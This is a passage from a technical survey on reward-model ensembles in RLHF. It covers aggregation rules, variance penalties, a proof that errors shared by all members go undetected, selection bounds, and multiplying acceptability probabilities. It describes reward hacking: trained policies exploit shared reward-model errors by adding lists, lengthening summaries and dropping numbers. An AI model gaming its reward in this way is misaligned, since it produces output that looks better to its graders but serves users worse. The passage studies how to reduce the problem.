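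Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization on their own, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean, but only about 20% under the variance penalty. Training on the mean evidently favoured answers that some of the models overrated.

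In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that taking the minimum score from three small output layers on one shared model worked about as well as taking the minimum from three separate reward models, with much less compute.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using preferences from real people. They compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. When the largest ensembles picked the best of 64 summaries, their choices beat the starting model's summaries 90.0% of the time with separate pretraining and 87.3% with shared pretraining, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. The rule for combining scores made little difference. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum did best only for smaller models on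 summaries. Coste and colleagues' noisy labels may explain why cautious rules helped more in their study, since random label errors affect differently seeded models in different ways.

Neither kind of ensemble prevented mistakes that all its members made. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries and the amount of text copied from the source. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers from them. Every reward model in the ensemble scored these changes as improvements.

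### Errors that all the reward models share

Averaging can't remove errors that all members share, as shown earlier. Afrin and Shihab's August 2026 paper shows that disagreement between the models doesn't measure those errors either. Suppose reward model j's error on an answer is c + u_j, where c is the same for all m models and the u_j are independent of c and of each other, with equal variances. Then

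variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/m

expected disagreement = (1 − 1/m) Var(u)

where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores, the quantity that the variance penalty uses. The shared error c doesn't appear in it at all. With five models, Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 1 give a disagreement of 0.8 and an error variance of 0.2. If Var(c) is 0.8 and Var(u) is 0.2, disagreement falls to 0.16 and the error variance rises to 0.84. The ensemble that agrees more is much less accurate.

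They also prove that the shared error can't be detected from the scores alone. If all five models score lists one point higher, the scores are the same whether lists are one point better or all five models are wrong. Telling the cases apart requires outside evidence, such as human labels or a test of whether the answer is correct.

Another result bounds how much a search can gain from errors. Suppose a system generates K candidates and picks the one with the highest average score. Let z_k be the average error on candidate k, and suppose its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with mean zero and variance v. For any λ > 0,

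E[max z_k] ≤ (1/λ) ln Σ_k E[exp(λz_k)] ≤ (ln K)/λ + λv/2

Choosing the best λ gives a bound of √(2v ln K). Apart from any constant offset for the prompt, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most this much on average, and its quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice as much on average. With v = 0.25, the bound on overstatement rises slowly, from 1.18 for 16 candidates to 1.67 for 256. The bound extends to a search that adapts to earlier scores only if the errors meet the same conditions given everything the search has learned, which they may not in reinforcement learning.

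In one experiment, Afrin and Shihab compared four reward models from three families with a separate reference reward model. The four models' errors were so similar that together they were equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. That figure may be too low because, as in Apollo's comparison, noise in the reference counts as a shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove that a second reference with independent errors would remove this distortion, but such references are hard to find.

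Another experiment avoided the problem by using school mathematics questions with known answers. A very small language model that was right only 3% of the time wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test questions, and five reward models chose among them.

| Rule | Questions with a correct answer selected |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
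| Perfect selection | 44 |

The cautious rules beat the mean by one question, far too little to establish a difference. Using all five models raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points over the average single model, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. It also reduced how much the scores overrated the selected answers. All the rules were still far from perfect selection.

### Multiplying the probabilities of being acceptable

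Sometimes the reward models measure different properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and an answer needs both. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call an answer good on a property if people would prefer it to a reference answer. For harmlessness, the reference might be a polite refusal. If property i's reward model scores the reference s_i, the probability of being good is p_i = σ(r_i − s_i), where σ converts log-odds to a probability. They train on

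Σ_i ln p_i

which is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities. If the judgements are independent given the prompt and the answer, the product is the probability that the answer is good on every property.

| Probabilities of being helpful and harmless | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.45 and 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
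| 0.25 and 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The first two rows are Wang and colleagues' example. Adding raw scores can't separate these answers, because a very high harmlessness score makes up for poor helpfulness. The linear pool separates them but puts the fourth answer slightly above the third, although the fourth is probably unhelpful. The product prefers the balanced answer in both pairs. It ranks answers as an unnormalized geometric mean would. That ranking is right for the chance that two independent conditions both hold, but wrong for two opinions about one event. If two reward models both give an answer a 0.9 chance of being helpful, multiplying to get 0.81 would also be wrong.

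The logarithm also limits how much an extreme score can add to the reward. Raising p_i from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to a raw Bradley–Terry score, which makes the answer ten times as likely after training with a KL penalty of strength 1. The same change makes the answer only 1% more likely under the transformed reward. A low probability still reduces the reward sharply, so training concentrates on improving answers that fail one of the requirements.

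Wang and colleagues trained a small version of PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless, and compared their sum of transformed rewards with the best weighted sum of the raw scores. At every distance from the starting model, training with their sum produced more answers that beat the starting model's median on both properties. They attribute the gain at short distances mainly to requiring both properties, and the larger gain at long distances to less reward hacking. In separate tests on one property at a time, the transformed reward also led to fewer needless lists and fewer stock suggestions to consult a professional. The measure of success favours their sum, because it required both properties and their sum was designed for that goal. The comparison also didn't include averaged win probabilities.
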